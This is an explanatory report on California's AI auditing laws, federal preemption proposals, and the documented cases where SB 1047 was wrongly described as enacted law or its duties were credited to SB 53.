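Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, and neither requires anyone to audit a frontier model.

SB 813 sets up "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems and must remain independent of the companies they assess. Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* says the framework is voluntary and starts on 1 January, which means 2027. A California Assembly analysis of the bill describes these organizations as "effectively super-auditors" that can judge whether a model exceeds the legal minimum. AI safety groups supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

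AB 1405 creates a state registry for auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, explains that the bill's minimum standards were for audits carried out under a state statute. SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to have audits, so there are none under it for those standards to cover.

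If the legislature ever restores the compulsory audits it cut from SB 53, the two laws will already have given California a registry of auditors and rules for them.

### Federal preemption

Congress can override, or "preempt", state law, and several federal proposals would do so for AI. The California Attorney General urged Congress to drop one of them, a provision in the annual defence authorisation bill. A group of state attorneys general argued in a separate letter that states must remain free to address AI's risks.

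In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years. The preemption would apply to state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). SB 53 is an obvious candidate for preemption because its main duties fall on the companies that develop the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

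There is also a dispute over whether the executive branch can override state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC says no president or agency can do so, and that the group has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025. After the November midterms, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

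SB 53 allows for such a standard in two ways. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of California's if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. The law also contains a clause making it inapplicable where federal law preempts it, so Congress could override some of its requirements and leave the rest in force.

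## Where is SB 1047 described as law, and how does the mistake arise?

The clearest case is *Good Practices for Institutional Organization of Research Institutes* (Ajanović, Merzić and colleagues, 2025), which says that California adopted SB 1047 in August 2024 and describes its duties as if companies already had to obey them. The paper appeared about three months after the veto. Other writers have made smaller mistakes, such as calling the bill pending after Newsom had vetoed it, and at least one person seems to have attributed duties from SB 1047 to SB 53.

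### An outright error

The paper's 13 authors belong to an association of scientists from Bosnia and Herzegovina. According to their biographies, they include engineers, computer scientists, a physicist and a doctor, but no lawyers. They wrote the paper in Bosnian, apart from an English title and abstract, for a wide readership that includes policymakers.

Ajanović and colleagues mention SB 1047 twice in a section on ethics and regulation. They first write that California has introduced its own AI law under that name. Later, after describing the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, they write that California "adopted SB 1047" in August 2024 and that companies "must" set up safety protocols before training, including a way to shut a model down in an emergency (both quotations are translated). They also list regular audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a ban on using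 models that pose a serious risk of harm, and protection for whistleblowers. They call SB 1047 the first law of its kind in the United States.

The paper's summary of the enrolled bill is mostly sound. Its weakest point is CalCompute, which it presents as a state computing system that the law establishes, although the bill provided only for planning one. The serious error is that the paper treats the bill as law. The passage is in the present tense throughout, and the section never mentions the governor's veto.

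The paper calls SB 1047 a *zakon* (law), whereas the Bosnian term for a bill is *prijedlog zakona* (proposed law), so loose translation does not explain the error. The paper's verb, *usvojiti*, would be ambiguous on its own, because it might mean only that the legislature had passed the bill.

### From "passed" to "adopted"

The paper cites a roundup of news stories by Wes Davis in The Verge, a technology news site, for the claim that California adopted SB 1047. The roundup is dated 3 September 2024, after the legislature's final vote but before the veto. Its title calls SB 1047 "California's Bid to Govern AI", which describes an attempt rather than an adopted law.

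A copy of the roundup on techyes' *California ai regulation news stories* makes it possible to compare the two texts:

| Point | The Verge | The Bosnian paper, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The legislature "recently passed" it | California "adopted" it |
| What it was | A bill | A law |
| Duties | It "would obligate" companies | Companies "must" |
| Novelty | "One of the US's first" frameworks for AI | "The first of its kind" in the US |
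| Governor | Newsom "hasn't indicated whether he will sign" | No mention |

Most of these changes are small, and a writer condensing a news story could make them without noticing. Leaving out the governor was the most serious change, because The Verge had called the bill's future "hazy".

The mistake is easier to make because "pass" can refer to a legislature's vote or to the whole process of making a law. The Verge's report of the Assembly vote, reproduced in techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*, used "passed" for SB 1047, which Newsom had not signed. De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* uses the same word for two AI auditing laws of 2026 that he had signed. The bill's name adds to the confusion because it includes the word "Act", although the bill had not been enacted. The Verge also called the bill "one of the first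 significant regulations" of AI in the country, and only the "would" in the next sentence shows that the rules were not yet binding.

Careful writers say at once whether a bill that passed the legislature has also been signed. In *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report that the legislature has passed a set of AI bills, then add in the next sentence that Newsom has signed several and the rest await his signature or veto.

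The Bosnian paper's reference list shows that its authors consulted another web page on 8 September 2024, the day before SB 1047 reached Newsom's desk. They probably drafted the passage around then and didn't check it again before publication. Rechecking the roundup would have helped, because The Verge later put its report of the veto at the top of the list of stories. In the techyes copy, however, the introduction above the list still describes Newsom as undecided.

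The roundup can't be the paper's only source, because its introduction and story summaries don't mention the 72-hour deadline or CalCompute. Those details may come from the full articles it links to. Still, the paper cites the roundup in the sentence that contains the error. News from the weeks between the bill's passage and its veto is therefore the only source of the mistake that is shown to have misled anyone.

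### Out-of-date wording and missing labels

A less serious error is to describe the bill as undecided after Newsom had vetoed it. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024), dated October 2024, does this in places. Its abstract calls SB 1047 "pending", and its introduction says the bill awaits the governor's signature. It later refers to the bill as "this state law", which taken alone would be an outright error. Near the end, however, it reports the veto with the correct date and Newsom's main reasons, and it mentions the veto again in the conclusion.

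The paper seems to have been only partly updated. Its references show that Chun and colleagues consulted several web pages between 16 and 23 September, so they had probably written much of the text before the veto. Nearly the same paragraph about the veto appears twice, which suggests it was added in a hurry. Readers will learn what happened to the bill if they read to the end, but many people read only the abstract, which doesn't tell them.

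The paper also dates the bill's passage to 3 September, but the final vote was on 29 August. The error likely comes from the date of the enrolled text, which is listed as 3 September in FastDemocracy's list of the bill's versions.

Another fault is to quote the bill's duties in the present tense without giving its status. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025), which proposes regulating AI agents by how long they act without human involvement, comes close to this but avoids the error. An appendix states that the bill "requires" developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown before they begin training, but Osogami calls it a bill, and a footnote in the May 2025 version adds that the governor later vetoed it.

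People routinely describe bills in the present tense, writing that a bill "requires" something. This misleads readers who have no other way to learn that the bill failed. Osogami's footnote prevents that, but anyone who copied the sentence without the footnote would make the requirement look like existing law.

### Papers that state the veto

The veto was easy to discover, and other researchers writing at about the same time as Ajanović and colleagues described the bill's status correctly. In February 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos wrote of "the vetoed California Senate Bill 1047" and used "would have" for its provisions. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), from March, quotes one of the bill's duties with the words "must" and "take reasonable care", but states directly afterwards that SB 1047 "did not pass into law due to an executive veto". It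 cites the bill as a guide to what future American laws might contain.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the final report of the group that Newsom convened after the veto, also records the veto correctly, in a section headed "Changes Since SB 1047 Veto in September 2024". More recently, Perez discussed three proposals for shutdown requirements, two in California and one in Congress, and noted that none had become law.

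In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) correctly list SB 1047 as vetoed and note that SB 53 has no kill switch, but they also write that SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's civil penalties. SB 53 did drop SB 1047's fines based on training costs, but it has civil penalties of its own.

### Old news with new dates

An accurate story with the wrong date can also mislead readers. In *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI models*, Myrow (2024) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that California lawmakers had passed a bill to prevent AI-induced "catastrophes". The copy on the website of KUNM, a public radio station in New Mexico, is dated 6 December 2026, but the page's data show that the story was last modified on 30 August 2024, more than two years earlier.

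The problem could have begun at NPR rather than at the station, because the link to NPR's version in the page's code contains the same 2026 date.

The new date is unusually confusing because on 7 December 2026, the day after the supposed publication, California lawmakers introduced a new package of AI bills that includes shutdown plans. Anyone searching for news of the package could find Myrow's story and conclude that a bill had already passed. They would be less likely to conclude that it was law, because the headline says only that California "could be" the first state to set such standards. Nobody is known to have made either mistake because of this page.

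The copies on techyes have a similar problem. Their page titles include "Breaking News & Latest Updates 2026", but the stories are from 2024, and the copied roundup still describes the legislature as having "recently passed" SB 1047. A person would probably notice the older stories around it, but software that collects text by page title and date might not, and a chatbot that relied on such a page could repeat the outdated status. This could plausibly lead to the mistake, but there is no documented case of it.

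### Bill trackers

FastDemocracy's page still shows "veto pending" as the last action on the bill. That entry mentions the veto, so it doesn't explain well why people believe the bill became law. It is more likely to make readers think the legislature could still override Newsom.

The page's progress display is more likely to mislead. It lists four steps: "Introduced", "Passed Senate", "Passed Assembly" and "Became Law". Only the first three have dates. "Became Law" appears to be a standard stage in the display, one that SB 1047 never reached. But in plain text, without colours and symbols, it looks like the last event in the bill's history. The full list of actions further down the page correctly records the veto. Here too, no one is known to have been misled.

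### Two bills, one senator and one date

SB 1047 and SB 53 are easy to confuse because Wiener wrote both, and Governor Gavin Newsom acted on them exactly one year apart, on 29 September. In its announcement, Newsom's office describes SB 53 as a set of "commonsense guardrails" on the development of frontier models, a phrase that would suit either bill. Someone who remembers only that Newsom acted on Wiener's AI safety bill at the end of September could easily think he signed SB 1047.

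Some accurate accounts add to the risk of confusion by treating SB 1047 and SB 53 as one bill. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* is about SB 53, but "finally" suggests that the state had approved something it had been considering all along. The article does explain that Newsom had vetoed an earlier attempt. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a privacy think tank's explanation of the law, is more explicit. It says "the bill returned in 2025" and lists the disputed parts of SB 1047 that the bill no longer contained. The list is correct, but SB 53 was a separate bill, and a reader who took "returned" literally would think that SB 1047 had become law a year late and in a weaker form.

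Confusing SB 1047 with SB 53 is probably the most natural way for a non-specialist to make the mistake today, because SB 53 is in force and is California's law on frontier AI. However, no known error about SB 1047's status can be traced to this confusion. The Bosnian paper's error can't have come from it, because the paper appeared months before Newsom signed SB 53.

### SB 53 credited with SB 1047's duties

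People can also make the reverse mistake and attribute requirements to SB 53 that it doesn't have. The best example is in a CIO Dive article on what the new law means for businesses, where Jason Schloetzer, a business professor at Georgetown University, said that companies operating large data centres or fine-tuning large models "may be subject to certain direct obligations, such as hiring third-party auditors".

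SB 53 requires no one to hire an auditor, and its duties fall on model developers, not on data centres. SB 1047 covered all three of Schloetzer's subjects: audits, large computing clusters and fine-tuning. This suggests that he had the vetoed bill in mind. His mention of auditors could instead come from a draft of SB 53 that required audits from 2030, but that would not explain the data centres. Schloetzer also wrote "may", which makes the error milder than a flat statement would be.

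Two other descriptions of SB 53 are wrong or loose without pointing clearly to SB 1047:

- Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, write that developers must assess "systemic risks", demonstrate that they followed safety standards, and disclose and justify any "substantial modification" to a system. SB 53 does require a new transparency report for a substantially modified model, but the changes that a large developer must justify are those to its safety framework. "Systemic risk" is a term from the EU AI Act, which the paper describes in the preceding paragraph, so the confusion may be with European law.
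- The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, gives SB 53's maximum fine as US$10 million for repeated violations. The enacted law sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. SB 1047 did contain a $10 million cap, but it applied to cluster operators and auditors, so the matching number may be a coincidence.

None of these sources credits SB 53 with a shutdown duty.

The auditing laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 could lead more people to make this mistake. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could easily suggest that AI companies in California must now undergo audits. de Boer points out that no models are being audited under the laws yet and that the auditors' registry need not be fully running until 1 January 2029. A reader who knows of SB 53 and sees the word "audits" might associate the audits with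 that law, or might think that California had revived SB 1047's audit requirement. Both possibilities are guesses, with no documented cases.

### How common the mistakes are

No known study measures how often people describe SB 1047 as law, call it pending or attribute its duties to SB 53. The one clear case shows little more than that the research literature has described the bill as law at least once. More of the papers covered here state that it was vetoed, but they are not a random sample, so the comparison can't be used to estimate how common the mistake is.

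The known cases could easily be an undercount. The clearest one is in Bosnian, so a search for English phrases such as "SB 1047 requires" would miss it. Searches also produce false alarms. In Osogami's paper, for example, a footnote corrects the suspicious sentence in the appendix. A proper count would mean checking in full each text in a defined set, written after 29 September 2024 and covering several languages.

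The mistake is even less well documented in company filings, government documents and chatbot answers, with no known example whose wording and date can both be checked. Chatbots are the hardest to study because answers to the same question can vary by model and by day, and most answers leave no public record.
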